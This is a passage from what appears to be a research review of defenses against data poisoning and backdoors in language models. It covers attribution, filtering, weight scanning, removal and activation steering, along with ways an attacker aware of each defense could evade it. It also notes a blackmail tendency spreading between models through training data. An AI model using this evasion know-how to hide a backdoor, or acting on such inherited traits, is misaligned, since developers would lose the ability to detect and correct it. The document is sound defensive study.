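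Dasgupta points out that an attacker could stay close to the trusted path and make only a few wrong moves at important moments. The classifier is meant to help with this, but there is no proof that it would stop an attacker who knew how it worked. The check on rewards also needs a reliable measure of how well each stage went, and developers often use demonstrations because they lack one.

### Removing influential examples

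A developer who has noticed an unwanted behavior can look for the examples that caused it. The best method in *GhostBusters* roughly halved the unwanted mentions by replacing 1 percent of the poisoned answers. Rosser and colleagues also report that a method called GradDiff identifies the poisoned trait without a prior description of it, which removes one obstacle to using attribution in practice.

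Shi and colleagues use one score for both attack and defense. It measures how much more strongly a reward model's safety-related features activate on the preferred response than on the rejected one. The attack flips the preference labels of the highest-scoring comparisons, and the defense discards the lowest-scoring comparisons. Discarding a small share of the data improved the reward model's safety.

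Flipping a comparison's label negates its score. The comparisons most useful to the attacker have the highest scores, so once flipped they have the lowest scores in the dataset, and a defender using the same features would discard them first. An attacker who knew this would have to flip comparisons with scores closer to zero, which should weaken the attack. The defense does not protect against attacks unrelated to the features it measures, such as one that promotes a company.

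Attribution methods give no general guarantee against an attacker who expects them. The attacker could spread the effect over many examples so that no single example has much influence, as in the squared-cost attack on the lake data.

### Traits that survive filtering

Developers also remove training examples that show an unwanted trait, but this can fail even when the filter finds all the obvious cases. Rosser and colleagues describe work by Conmy in which negative emotion, political censorship and a tendency to blackmail passed from one model to another through training data, and filtering out the obvious examples did not always prevent this.

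*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* discusses several possible reasons. Some examples may show the trait so mildly that a filter misses them, and the trained model may then show it more strongly. Another possible reason is subliminal learning. Anthropic reports that it can spread even misalignment through data that looks completely harmless, so a filter that judges each example by its meaning would not catch it. Using a different base model for the student prevents subliminal learning, but not cross-family attacks like the one in *Phantom Transfer*.

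### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Many users download a model without its training data, so they can look for a backdoor only in the model. *Watch the Weights (2025)* proposes examining the weights directly, partly because test data may not contain anything like the unknown trigger. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original model. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, including backdoors, that researchers had planted in test models. It requires access to the original model and could miss a backdoor already present there.

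The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies on two other signs of a backdoor. Models with backdoors tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so the scanner can sometimes get a model to reproduce them. Triggers also cause distinctive patterns in the model's outputs and in its attention, the mechanism by which it relates different parts of a text. The first sign would be less useful if the poisoned examples did not show the behavior, as with the number lists behind the German backdoor, because a model that had memorized those lists would reproduce only numbers.

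*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares a range of detection methods on a benchmark and reports that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoors. The benchmark includes backdoors designed to avoid detection. According to *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, training for such a backdoor makes the model's internal activity on triggered prompts match that of a clean model. This removes the signal that many detectors look for and directly tests them against an attacker who knows about the defense.

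Qin, Hua and colleagues made the defender's task easier by assuming that the defender already knew the bad behavior and only had to find the trigger. They also considered only meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028, and not arbitrary strings. Their methods found the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Removing a backdoor after training

A developer could also try to disable a backdoor without finding its trigger. The Russian news article *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes three recent methods. One removes the directions in a model's fine-tuned weights that carry the backdoor's influence, and lowered the attack's success rate from nearly 100 percent to less than 10 percent. Another adds separate components during training and steers the backdoor into one, which the developer then switches off. In most tests on four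 model families, this lowered the success rate from 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent.

The third method is for developers who know nothing about the backdoor and have no clean model for comparison. They plant different backdoors in copies of the model and find the internal components that all these backdoors use. They then suppress those components and train the model briefly on ordinary tasks to repair the resulting damage. This works only if the attacker's backdoor uses the same components, and an attacker who knew about the method might be able to avoid them.

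A low attack success rate after treatment also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, a treated backdoor might still respond to a variation of its trigger or return after more training.

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used it to try to disable the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction derived from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models worked no better than a random one. No single vector disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

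A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. This may explain why Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, who had fine-tuned their models on known backdoor datasets, had more success, making about 80 percent of backdoored responses safe. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a developer who used only such tests could think the steering was harmless.
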